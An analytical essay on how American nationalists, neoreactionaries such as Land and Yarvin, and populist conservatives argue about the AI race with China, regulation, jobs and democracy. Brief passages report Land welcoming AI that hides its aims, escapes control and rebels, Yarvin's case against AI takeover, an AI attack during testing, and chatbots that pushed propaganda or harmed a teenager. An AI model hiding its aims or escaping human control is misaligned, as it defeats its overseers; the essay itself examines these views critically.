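In his February 2025 speech in Paris, quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance said that foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech. He added that authoritarian regimes had used it to strengthen their armies and spread propaganda abroad. These are good reasons to oppose the Chinese government's use of AI, but they don't yet show that a Chinese victory would be bad enough to justify taking extra risks with the technology.

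Aschenbrenner had a more serious reason for concluding that the free world had to prevail. He argued that superintelligence could let a dictatorship last indefinitely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, and some have fallen when those people refused. A dictator with superintelligent systems and robots might not need anybody's loyalty, and could use AI to watch every citizen for signs of dissent.

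People outside the right share some of this fear. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated AI worldwide, it would spread models "with CCP [Chinese Communist Party] characteristics". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 for keeping advanced chips from China, warning that its government would act with far fewer restraints abroad if it caught up with the United States in AI.

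Fang thinks America's own record undermines the moral argument, since American companies sell surveillance tools too and people can manipulate American models for political ends. His example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. Supporters of the race can correctly reply that America only has to be better than China. But being better depends on courts, elections and laws that limit what American officials and companies can do with AI, so people who oppose most of those laws weaken their own reason for wanting America to win.

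The comparison with the risk of haste needs some arithmetic. Suppose that an American victory has a cost of 0, a global disaster has a cost of 1, and a Chinese victory has a cost of e, somewhere between them. Researchers who model races call e "enmity". Let Δq be the amount by which hurrying reduces the probability of a Chinese victory, and Δr the amount by which it raises the probability of a disaster. Hurrying is then better on average if

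e × Δq > Δr.

For example, suppose that hurrying makes a Chinese victory 10 percentage points less likely and a disaster 3 points more likely. Hurrying is then worth it only for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be more than 30% as bad as the disaster. If "disaster" means that everyone dies, many people would put the figure below 30%, because people living under a dictatorship can still hope to outlast it. Aschenbrenner's claim about a permanent dictatorship matters so much because, if it is true, a Chinese victory would be much closer to being as bad as the disaster.

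He also thought that a healthy American lead would make AI safer, because a country can stop to solve a safety problem if it is two years ahead but not if it is two months ahead. On this view, Δr could even be negative, because moving fast now would give the leader time to be careful later. But the leader would have to use its lead for safety, even though the fear of China that created the lead and the companies' desire to stay ahead of one another would remain.

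### Time lost to regulation

In the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the speech's best-known line, that the AI future won't be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

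Americans who oppose delay sometimes simply assert that any hesitation helps China. Comparing the length of a delay with the length of the American lead makes their argument easier to judge. If American companies are a year ahead, a testing requirement that takes a month leaves them eleven months ahead. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading by a lot. If he was right, the country could take some precautions without losing its lead. If the lead is only a few weeks, regulation becomes more dangerous to the American position, but so does any accident caused by rushing.

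Vance's Paris speech also suggests that safety rules aren't the main thing holding America back. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, which take years to build. A rule that made a company test a model while it waited for its next data centre might not delay it at all.

If Congress regulated AI products sold in the United States, the law would also apply to Chinese companies selling there. The nationalist objection is strongest against laws on how American companies train their models, because those laws would not bind their Chinese competitors. Yet some rules on training could protect the American lead, such as a requirement to guard models against theft.

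The premise also requires that lost time can't be recovered. In most industries, a country that falls behind can catch up by spending more or copying the leader, as China has done in shipbuilding. The loss would be permanent only if advances in AI sped up further AI research so much that the leader kept pulling away. This premise and the claim about a lasting advantage therefore both depend on that feedback loop.

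### Security hawks, economic nationalists and defenders of the West

People who want to beat China disagree about what winning means, and this affects how much regulation they will accept.

Security hawks want to win the AI race for military superiority. They can support strict rules at home, because an unsafe or stolen system would be no help in a war. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, which is far from a libertarian policy. Amodei wanted to deny China chips, but by September 2026 he was also arguing that the industry should slow down to give companies and governments time to identify and reduce dangers. A hawk can consistently accept safety rules if export controls slow China more than the rules slow America. This is the most defensible version of the argument, because it accounts for both the danger of losing to China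 and the danger of unsafe AI.

Economic nationalists want American technology to become the world's standard. Sacks has said that market share is the measure of victory. In his view, America will have won if the world runs on American chips and models, and lost if it runs on those of the Chinese companies Huawei and DeepSeek. This helps explain why he supported chip sales to China that many security hawks opposed. Vance promised in Paris to keep American AI the "gold standard" and to make the United States the partner that other countries choose.

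The Wilson Center's *Preserving the Ideals of the Enlightenment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the Paris summit, warns that regulation could push innovation towards China's state-centred model. Vance criticised Europe on different grounds, saying that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies and objecting to the European Union's rules on online content and privacy. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he refused to sign the summit's final statement.

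Vance's goal includes factories and wages as well as exports. Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, found in a 2024 profile that Vance believed national strength came mostly from making things at home, and that he blamed Europe's weakness on the loss of its industry. In his American Dynamism speech, Vance called cheap labour a drug that kept companies from innovating, whether it came from foreign factories or immigration. He argued that tariffs and limits on immigration would push companies to invest in better machines, which would make American workers more productive and better paid. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly said in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025) that America had grown complacent over the past few decades, and that renewing the nation would require reviving its science and industry.

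Vance used this theory to argue that populists and technology investors had the same enemy. His example was the cash machine, which many people in the 1970s expected to replace bank tellers. He said that more people now work in customer service in finance than when the machine appeared, and that they earn more. But the number of American bank tellers has fallen since around 2010 as customers have moved online, which makes the example less reassuring than he suggested. Vance also recalled a dinner in 2016 or 2017 at which he asked a technology chief executive what would replace the sense of purpose people get from work. The executive answered "digital, fully immersive gaming". Vance told the story to criticize him, but beating China would not by itself prevent that outcome in America.

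The economic version of the argument is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on superintelligence, but it is a weaker reason to take risks. Losing sales to Huawei would hurt American companies, though they could compete for those customers again a few years later. Someone who defines victory as market share therefore can't easily argue against a safety rule by warning of permanent defeat.

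Karp and Zamiska see the contest as one between civilisations. They argue that Silicon Valley has lost its way because its best engineers built delivery apps instead of strengthening the country's defences, and because it treats the government as an obstacle. They think engineers owe something to the nation that made their success possible. Karp has said that Palantir's mission was always to make the West, and especially America, the strongest it has ever been, for global peace and prosperity. In a February 2025 letter to shareholders, he quoted the political scientist Samuel Huntington's view that the West rose through its superiority in organised violence rather than in ideas.

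This version explains most fully why an engineer should care who wins, which the other two mostly take for granted. But its own side is hard to define. Western Europe belongs to the West on any definition, yet Vance treated European regulation as a threat to American companies. Talk of civilisations also makes compromise harder, since two governments can divide a market or sign an arms treaty more easily than they can settle which way of life should survive. In the inequality above, it pushes e towards 1 without new evidence about what a Chinese victory would involve.

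Karp and Zamiska's position isn't necessarily ultranationalist in Griffin's sense, because they want to defend liberal democracies. How Palantir's customers use its products is a separate matter, but it is a fair test of whether the defence of liberal values is sincere.

### Vance's tone by September 2026

Vance said in Paris that AI would never replace human beings, and he showed little patience with people who worried about it. By September 2026 he sounded much more uneasy. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports an interview with the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford in which Vance described a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model and said it made him very uncomfortable. He also called using AI for marriage advice "kind of satanic". In May he had told graduates of the Air Force Academy that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

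Even so, Vance did not support slowing AI development. On 14 September, after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned about the dangers of rapid development, reporters asked Vance about the calls for limits. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he told them Americans shouldn't be scared, and that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The Tribune's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* adds that he called the risks a concern and said any rules should ideally have the agreement of both Congress and the White House. But he also said the United States had to stay ahead of China in a long-term AI race.

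Vance was already suspicious of the companies in 2024, when GZERO Media reported that he regarded their talk of existential risk as a lobbying tactic to win friendlier regulation. But his view of at least one of the people making the warnings had changed. Days after the Trojan horse remark, he told the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's belief was not about regulatory capture. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* reports that in the same answer Vance rejected "a one-world governance structure" for AI, much as Thiel does. He told developers who believed they were building Frankenstein to stop, or, if it was too late, to build defences. He also complained that companies were being denied tools to protect themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models.

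Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, dismissed this as a "half-skeptical act" and called it a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. The electoral motive is plausible, and Vance had not endorsed a pause or any particular rule. But his doubts about technology companies and his worries about work are older than the 2026 campaign, so he didn't adopt all of these views to win votes.

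Vance held to the same position in an NBC interview in early October. According to 72news.ru's *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026), a Russian report, he compared the excitement over AI to the coronavirus pandemic. He accepted that the risks were real, but said that the companies that make AI should bear the main responsibility for controlling it, and that current attempts at regulation would let them escape that responsibility.

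Vance's advice that a company should stop when a system is too dangerous fits badly with the race argument. If China will build advanced AI regardless, an American company that stops lets China get ahead, which Vance says the country must not do. If stopping is still right in such cases, then a Chinese victory isn't always worse than the risk of haste. His advice also leaves a practical problem, because a company that stops on its own loses customers and investors to American competitors that carry on. The usual remedy is a rule that binds all of them.

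## Ultranationalist and anti-democratic thinkers on AI

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger whom Vance has cited as an influence, wants to replace American democracy with a monarchy (Kritik Bakış, *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, 2026, a repost of a New Yorker article). Yarvin and Nick Land, the main neoreactionaries, are more accurately called anti-democratic than ultranationalist. They meet the anti-parliamentary half of Griffin's definition of ultranationalism but mostly fail the other half, because neither puts the nation first. Rosenberg writes in *A theorist of American authoritarianism* (2026) that Yarvin would find even a white nationalist from the extremist group Patriot Front too democratic.

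Land and Yarvin also disagree about AI. Land expects machine intelligence to escape human control and welcomes the prospect. Yarvin thinks it can't escape, but he expects it to destroy a great many jobs.

### Land's "Meltdown"

Land was teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick when he gave a talk about capitalism and machines at a conference in 1994. *Meltdown*, the text of that talk, mixes French philosophy, cyberpunk fiction and bacteriology, and much of it is deliberately hard to follow. Its argument rests on a fairly simple feedback loop, in which trade rewards better machines and better machines make more trade possible. Each turn weakens the institutions that might have controlled the loop, until markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" and governments try to take charge too late.

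Land thinks that not even capitalists control this process. Investors get rich only if they maximise profit, and one who put human welfare first would lose out to others who didn't. Machines remove the cost of workers, and the human species then becomes an obstacle too, "a problem, drag" in his phrase. He predicts that nothing human will survive the near future. As Epoch Magazine explains, Land accepts that empires, banks and laws exist but treats them as surface effects of the runaway process.

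The loop reasonably describes the pressure on an AI company that would like to slow down when its competitors won't. But Land treats this pressure as irresistible, and his evidence for that is poor. He lists states that global commerce has supposedly wrecked, including Napoleon's trading bloc and the Third Reich, but it was mostly armies that defeated them. Governments have also stopped trades that were still profitable, as Britain did when it banned the slave trade in 1807.

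Land's remarks on AI have held up better. He distinguished programs that follow rules written in advance from "connectionist" systems, now better known as neural networks, and expected the second kind to behave in ways nobody could predict. Today's frontier models are neural networks, and their developers often can't explain or foresee what they do. Land also imagined AI as a slave under built-in rules of obedience, with police already waiting for it, so that it would have to be cunning from the start. Many AI safety researchers also worry about a system that hides its aims, but Land is on the machine's side.

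These ideas conflict with nationalism. Land counts the nation, along with the family and the community, among the "pseudo-organic unities" that people cling to out of fear. He says that as money and power move into computer networks, they tend to erase the features of particular territories. He also quotes the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push it further, and who compared withdrawal to fascist economics. Land favors pushing it further. He describes Western protectionism as a panic reaction by countries losing their privileges, a description that would also apply to the tariffs Vance defends.

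In this account, no country could win an AI race, because the process would also overrun whichever country came first. If any place is ahead, it is China. One of the talk's best-known lines is "Neo-China arrives from the future", and Land later moved to Shanghai.

### Land's case against democracy

By 2012 Land had moved from the radical left to the radical right. His essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (Land, 2012) argues that democracy consumes the wealth that capitalism creates. He takes the main step of this argument from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an anarcho-capitalist economist, who argued that a king has reason to protect his country's long-term value because he owns it and can pass it on, while an elected official only has the use of it for a few years.

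Suppose a public asset yields $10 million a year indefinitely, and future income is discounted at 5% a year. An owner who expects to keep the asset values it at 10 ÷ 0.05 = $200 million, so he won't ruin it for a quick gain of $50 million. An official who leaves in four years counts only four payments, worth about $35 million today, so he takes the $50 million. Land adds that the official has even more reason to loot the asset because whatever he leaves behind goes to his political enemies.

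The incentive is real, but the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Kings often feared losing their thrones, and many borrowed and spent recklessly on wars. Parties outlast the politicians who lead them, and voters care about their children. Most rich countries are also democracies, which is evidence against Land's view. He replies that industry came first and democracy followed, so democracy only looks like a cause of growth. This may describe nineteenth-century Britain, but *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that countries that became democratic were about 20% richer after 25 years than they would otherwise have been.

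Land connects the argument to technology through "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the universities, media and bureaucracies that he thinks really govern the West. In a profile of Land for The New World, d'Ancona quotes Land's complaint that these institutions obstruct "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Someone who accepts this theory will see any AI safety law as the Cathedral defending itself, and so can't use the theory to tell a good rule from a bad one.

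The essay also discusses race at length. Land describes condemning racism as a religious dogma and writes sympathetically about people who believe in innate differences between races, which is one reason the far right reads him. But he ends by predicting that biotechnology will let populations rewrite their own genes until people and their technology become indistinguishable, which would leave racial nationalists little to preserve.

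Land does not expect the West to lead either. He describes three possible futures and finds a new modernity centred on China the most plausible. The others are a dark age and a Western revival. He thinks the revival would need sweeping cuts to government and probably a civilisational disaster first. An American nationalist could want the revival, but would hardly want the disaster.

### Yarvin's state as a company

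Yarvin wrote his early work under the name Mencius Moldbug, and *The Dark Enlightenment* quotes it at length. He abandoned libertarianism after concluding that nobody can permanently limit a state. He also thought that whoever runs a state won't give it up, so he proposed making the state efficient instead. In his system, neocameralism, a state is a business that owns a country. Shareholders elect a board, and the board hires and fires a chief executive. Residents are customers who have no vote but can leave if they dislike the service, an arrangement Land sums up as "No voice, free exit."

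Yarvin's historical models are Frederick the Great's Prussia and modern Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. Prussia is a bad example of free exit because many of Frederick's subjects were serfs who couldn't leave their lord's estate. People who want to leave also need a country to go to, and a family with a mortgage and elderly parents can't change countries as easily as a customer changes phone companies.

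AI creates a much bigger problem for the plan. A company-state treats its residents well because they make money for it. For example, a resident who pays $20,000 a year in tax and costs $15,000 in services earns the state $5,000. If AI takes over most of the work and a typical resident can pay only $5,000, the state loses $10,000 a year on each one. Shareholders would then prefer the residents to leave, so residents could no longer protect themselves by threatening to go.

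Yarvin has described half of this problem himself. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), he compared AI to the "resource curse", in which a country strikes oil and everything else gets worse. Oil money makes it easier to buy goods abroad than to make them at home, so demand for ordinary workers collapses. People who can't sell their labour have to use political power to get an income. He expects AI to have the same effect on designers, translators, lawyers and accountants. But residents of a neocameralist state would have no political power to use.

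In the interview, Yarvin said that maximising GDP only maximises pleasure, and that economic management should instead ensure that someone needs the work of every normal, healthy person. This position is closer to Vance's or Bannon's than to Andreessen's. It is hard to see why shareholders would choose it, since they profit from replacing workers. Yarvin now talks about an "accountable monarchy" whose supreme law is the health of the people, but it is unclear who would make the monarch obey that law.

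### Yarvin on the danger from AI

In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, a post in his newsletter Gray Mirror, Yarvin denies that AI poses any risk of taking over. He argues that being cleverer helps less and less beyond the level of the smartest people alive. One reason he gives is that a superintelligent system would still have to act through ordinary humans. For example, a system administrator would ignore a strange message in a computer log, however brilliant its author. Another is that intelligence can't make up for missing information. If nobody has ever seen the Emperor of China's nose, a brilliant machine can only guess its length, while the Emperor's doctor can measure it.

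In another article, which a reader summarised in the LessWrong forum discussion *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*, Yarvin added that AI acts only in the virtual world and depends on people for electricity. He thinks this makes humans the masters and AI the slave. Land also pictured AI as a slave but concluded that it would rebel.

Yarvin is right that intelligence can't replace missing information. But a system connected to the internet can collect information, and its owners have a reason to keep it powered while it makes money. One reader of the post pointed out that chess programs far surpass the best humans, so performance doesn't always level off near human level. The same reader mentioned Log4Shell, a software flaw that went unnoticed for years on millions of computers. Computer security may be full of such flaws, which would make it one of the areas where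 extra intelligence helps most. The attack by AI during testing that the Cato Institute analysed in August 2026 also makes hacking a poor example for Yarvin's argument.

The post ends with a proof, only partly a joke, that anyone who wants to do the most good should be a monarchist. Its premises are that government is potentially the most effective organisation and that every effective large organisation has one person in command, so an effective government must be a monarchy. These premises don't establish the conclusion. Companies with powerful chief executives work inside a system of courts, competitors and bankruptcy, and many of them fail. A failed monarchy can also ruin its subjects, whereas a failed company's customers go elsewhere.

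Yarvin is also skeptical of the AI race. He told McCormack that American models were only six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that progress might level off. He worried more about China's factories. In one scenario he sketched, Beijing converts its trade surplus into gold and stops lending to America, which is left with little to sell except raw materials.

Land and Yarvin first met in early 2026, at a party in San Francisco. Yarvin speculated that once machines had taken all the jobs, people might earn money by selling their organs. Land replied that the robots wouldn't need organs.

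### Reactionary modernism and the Futurists

Enthusiasm for machines combined with contempt for democracy has a well-known precedent. In *Reactionary Modernism* (1984), the historian Jeffrey Herf studied right-wing German writers and engineers of the 1920s and 1930s, among them Ernst Jünger and Oswald Spengler. Many German nationalists had dismissed technology as part of a soulless, foreign "civilisation", but Herf's subjects made it part of German "culture" and described machines as an expression of national will and beauty. This let them demand modern industry and weapons while rejecting liberalism and the Enlightenment. They blamed the evils of capitalism on commerce and finance, which antisemites among them identified with Jews.

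The Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti celebrated speed, cars and factories in his 1909 manifesto, and glorified war as the world's only hygiene. In 1919 he joined Mussolini's new fascist movement and helped write its first programme. Andreessen names him as one of the patron saints of techno-optimism and adapts a passage from the 1909 manifesto about beauty existing only in struggle, replacing poetry with technology.

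This shows that Andreessen knows the text and likes its tone, but not that he shares Marinetti's politics, since his list also includes Bertrand Russell, a socialist who was jailed for opposing the First World War. Left-wing critics who speak of "techno-fascism" need better evidence than the list.

The comparison with the Germans Herf studied works best for the idea that a nation's technology expresses its character and that engineers owe the nation their service. Karp and Zamiska come closest to this idea, although they want to defend the liberal democracy that Herf's subjects wanted to destroy. Land and Yarvin share those writers' contempt for parliaments, but they admire the commerce those writers despised and don't ask technology to serve a people. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, Land joked that progressives' word for "reactionary modernism" is "fascism", and he told readers not to look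 to the 1930s for an alternative to democracy.

His complaint has some merit, because a state that treats its residents as customers isn't a fascist state. But it could still harm their rights. Residents of Yarvin's state would be no more able to remove their rulers than Germans were after 1933, even if the rulers cared only about profit.

### What ethnonationalists want from AI

Ethnonationalists, who define the nation by descent, have no common position on AI. Many see it as a weapon that their enemies currently hold. Andrew Torba, who founded the social network Gab and co-wrote a book in favour of Christian nationalism, published an essay in 2023 urging Christians to enter the AI arms race. He objected that the big companies were training chatbots to repeat liberal opinions. Gab later released its own chatbots, including one that imitated Adolf Hitler, and reporters at *Wired* found that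 some had been instructed to deny the Holocaust. Researchers publishing with the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic project at King's College London, have documented far-right users making propaganda with image and text generators.

This enthusiasm for a tool doesn't amount to support for acceleration in Andreessen's sense. A group that makes racist memes with an image generator doesn't need frontier models to improve quickly, and it would probably oppose the companies that build them.

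Ethnonationalists who oppose AI tend to object to the whole industrial system. Some draw on Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who warned in his 1995 manifesto that people would hand more and more decisions to intelligent machines until they could no longer switch them off. Kaczynski wasn't a white nationalist, but some self-described eco-fascists admire him, and the Christchurch murderer called himself one. According to the New Yorker article that Kritik Bakış reposted, the academic Benjamin Noys used the word "accelerationism" in 2008 for Land's vision of capitalism, and neo-Nazis adopted it after leftists did. The collapse these neo-Nazis hope for would presumably end AI research too.

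Immigration links AI to ethnic nationalism most directly. Yarvin told McCormack that importing workers who have no social ties to their employers is "already a robot economy". He treated migrant drivers and humanoid robots as the same economic problem, since both replace citizens whom nobody then needs. He also called mass immigration a deliberate con and a form of "population replacement", though he said that incentives drive it, not a secret committee. The economic worry deserves a serious answer, and someone could hold it without caring about ethnicity. But when Yarvin talks of replacement, he treats the newcomers' descent as the harm, which brings this part of his thinking close to ultranationalism.

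The attacks on Krishnan's appointment were part of the same dispute. Ethnonationalists who want America to win the AI race have to explain how it would do so without the Indian and Chinese engineers in its laboratories. They usually answer that Americans could fill the jobs or that AI soon will, but the second answer only shifts the problem to the next group of workers.

### Nationalist parties outside the United States

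Nationalist parties in other countries mostly ask for control of technology within their own borders. Framing AI as a race is less useful to them, since the leading companies are American or Chinese.

Alternative for Germany is the closest to the American tech right. It attacks EU internet rules as censorship and wants Germany to return to nuclear power, which would also help supply data centres. But its main target is the EU itself, so its case for fewer rules is also a case for returning authority to the German government.

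Marine Le Pen, the candidate of the National Front (now the National Rally), promised in her 2017 presidential programme to require companies to store French citizens' personal data on servers in France. The restriction was meant to protect French sovereignty.

India's Bharatiya Janata Party has governed since 2014 and can spend public money on the same goal. In March 2024 Narendra Modi's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth roughly $1.25 billion over five years. It funds models developed in India and a shared pool of at least 10,000 AI chips for startups and researchers. The programme is meant to speed up AI development, but through the kind of state planning that libertarians oppose.

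These examples suggest that American nationalists can't count on foreign nationalists as allies. A French nationalist who wants French data on French servers has reason to resist Sacks's hope of a world that runs on American technology, and an Indian nationalist who wants Indian models has reason to treat American models as a stopgap.

### Influence on American AI policy

Evidence of a writer's influence on policy can include, from weakest to strongest, citations, money, staffing, and the text of official decisions, but not merely knowing powerful people.

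Prominent people in technology and politics have cited or discussed these thinkers. Andreessen has called Land his favourite philosopher and lists him among his patron saints. Vance has cited Yarvin by name. Tucker Carlson spent close to half an hour of an October 2025 episode on Land's ideas about AI. When Land spoke in San Francisco, the audience included people who said they worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. But a reporter noticed that their questions weren't especially right-wing, and people may read Land for his predictions about machines without wanting to abolish elections.

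Money is weaker evidence here. Thiel's venture fund invested in Tlon, a software company that Yarvin founded, but that isn't a payment for policy. The founder of a hedge fund that uses AI to trade paid for Land's flight to San Francisco. The party's organiser founded a magazine that Thiel is rumoured to have funded, a rumour he declined to confirm. None of this money went to a campaign or lobbying group working on AI.

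There is even less evidence from staffing. The main AI jobs in Trump's second administration went to people such as Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios, whose public arguments concern market share, regulation and China. Kratsios once worked for Thiel, who invested in Yarvin's company, but these connections don't show what Kratsios believes. Vance is the exception because he holds high office and has cited Yarvin, though mainly on firing civil servants. His own arguments on AI resemble those of Sacks much more than anything Yarvin has written on the subject.

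The text of US policy decisions shows almost no sign of these thinkers' influence. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the December 2025 order against state AI laws focus on faster construction, lighter regulation and competition with China. Free-market think tanks and technology companies had asked for the same things for years. Neither document proposes limiting voting or giving shareholders control of the state, and neither presents the loss of human control as desirable. They also omit Yarvin's goal of finding work for everyone before raising GDP.

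Yarvin doesn't act as though his programme has won. The New Yorker profile *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*, by Ava Kofman, reports that he dismissed Trump's attacks on the government as a "vibes coup" and feared a backlash. emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen* quotes him as saying that Trump has the right reflexes but that "a reflex is not a plan".

The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* offers a subtler account, that Yarvin gave the tech right permission rather than new ideas. This is plausible, since an investor who already disliked regulators might feel freer to attack the whole system after reading someone who went much further. But influence of this kind leaves few traces, and the same investor might have said the same things without reading Yarvin. There is therefore no proof beyond citations that he and Land affected AI policy. The case for Yarvin's influence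 is stronger on the cuts to the civil service, because Vance named him while recommending a similar policy.

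## The populist and religious right's case against acceleration

Yarvin expects AI to leave many people with no work that anybody will pay for, and much of the American right shares that fear. Unlike him, populist and religious conservatives want voters and legislators to act on it. They start from the same nationalist premise as Vance and Sacks but conclude that America should restrain its AI companies.

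The two kinds of nationalist met at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, called the developers of superintelligence "traitors to our nation". A few hours after the talk, he confronted Palantir's Shyam Sankar, who had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism" and that its people were mostly secular globalists who wanted mass unemployment. He said they saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

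Sankar could fairly have answered that Palantir exists to serve the American military. Miller's description fits the post-humanists of effective accelerationism much better than it fits a defence contractor. But most of the conference's speakers distrusted the technology industry too, including some who thought AI could benefit the country.

### Work and the memory of deindustrialisation

Hawley made the argument about jobs in a speech at the same conference. He pointed to the country's 3.5 million truckers and to a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He asked what would replace those jobs: "Sweeping floors at a data center?"

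Hawley's deeper claim is that work makes people independent. In his view, a man who can't find work isn't free, because he can't support a family or provide for his future. Hawley (2026), in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, applied this to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and argued that paying a man to do nothing makes his problem worse. He would therefore reject Silicon Valley's favourite remedy even if the companies could afford it.

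Populists who warn of job losses from AI have a precedent in deindustrialisation. Politicians of both parties once promised that Americans who lost factory jobs to imports would find others. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Shock* (2016) that wages stayed low and unemployment stayed high in the most affected places for at least a decade. Hawley accepts that automation in one industry can create openings in another, but he writes that workers can't easily follow investment to a new place or trade. The precedent supports him on this point, though it doesn't show how many jobs AI will destroy.

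The evidence on whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring is still hard to interpret. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) cites the research firm Revelio Labs, which found that postings for entry-level jobs had fallen about 35% since January 2023. AI is a plausible cause, but employers were also cutting back after a hiring boom, and interest rates had risen sharply.

Miller goes further, arguing that if AI can learn any job faster than a person can, retraining is useless because machines will take the new jobs too. He puts the cost of supporting everyone at $20 trillion a year, which is nearly $60,000 for each American and roughly two-thirds of the country's annual output. Companies that did all the work might be able to pay that much. Miller doubts that they would keep paying for generations, and he has a point, since people whose work nobody needs couldn't pressure them by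 striking.

Some populists also extend the nationalist case for borders to machines. Miller complained that conservatives who want to keep foreigners out were ignoring the country's "digital borders". At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's podcast, called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). The comparison understates the economic worry, because immigrants spend their wages, which creates work for others, while an AI system buys nothing for itself. It also brings in some ugly ideas, as when Miller spoke of immigrants "out-breeding our native populations". That phrase comes close to defining the nation by descent, as ultranationalists do, though he didn't attack democratic government.

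The critics are weakest on what to do about jobs. In his 2025 speech, Hawley made a specific proposal to reserve most jobs for humans. Only people would drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents. This would protect truckers, but if driverless vehicles turn out to be safer, it would also lead to avoidable deaths, which is Andreessen's argument against delay. By June 2026 Hawley was asking the government to understand the job market and "commit resources" to helping workers adapt, without naming a programme or a sum. His AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make employers report the jobs they cut because of AI, which would improve the statistics but not prevent the cuts.

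Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, told the 2025 conference that conservatives should work with labour unions, which have long bargained over new machines. Few elected Republicans have wanted to strengthen unions.

### Technofeudalism

Bannon's word "technofeudalism" compares technology billionaires to medieval lords, who owned the land that everyone else had to work. Hawley described the same process without using the word. He said that every major product of the past twenty years, from smartphones to social media, had moved power "from us to them". In his view, companies now know almost everything about their users and can decide who gets to speak. He expects AI to entrench these companies further because it will let them do without workers.

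On the day Hawley spoke, the heads of the largest technology companies were at the White House. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman thanking Trump there for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president". Populists take scenes like this as a sign that the companies changed allegiance only because power changed hands.

Bannon doubts their loyalty to the country too. In his closing remarks at the conference, he complained about people in Silicon Valley who say "we're a network and not really a country". He was probably thinking of the "network state", the idea that online communities could found their own countries. Teitelbaum found that this kind of "exit" appealed to the technologists around Thiel. Nationalists have reason to worry if the people building the most powerful technology want to leave.

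Chronicles, a paleoconservative magazine, places Vance among the transhumanists, who want technology to carry humanity beyond its natural limits, and claims that his views on AI are identical to Andreessen's. Vance is indebted to Thiel, who gave at least $10 million to support his Senate campaign. But the claim that Vance and Andreessen have identical views goes too far, given Vance's support for tariffs and his later religious unease about AI.

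### Children and towns

The populists' most successful argument in Congress has been that chatbots harm children. Hawley invited the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, to testify before his Senate subcommittee. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to hide his distress and helped him plan his death. Hawley also cites a leaked Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors.

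In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. By June the full Senate had not voted on it, and he blamed pressure from technology companies.

Rules like this hardly conflict with the race against China. A company can stop its chatbot from flirting with a 13-year-old without slowing the training of its next model. That makes the argument about children easy to win but weak as an argument against acceleration itself.

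Data centres are different, because limits on building them restrict computing power. Hawley's example is Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000 people. Residents packed a school gymnasium to ask how a $6 billion data centre would affect their electricity bills, water and property values. The council approved the project, and a few weeks later voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. Hawley wants laws that make the companies supply their own power and protect local water, rather than a ban on such projects. These laws would raise costs for some of the richest companies in the world but wouldn't necessarily stop construction.

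### Machines as false gods

Unlike the arguments about work, power and children, the religious objection would apply even if AI development went well. Hawley built his speech on the ancient epic of Gilgamesh, a king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He took the moral to be that people are "creatures—not gods" and that their frailty is part of their dignity. Miller told the conference that AI developers have replaced God with a "sand-god" (silicon comes from sand), and that a machine with godlike powers could offer neither love nor salvation.

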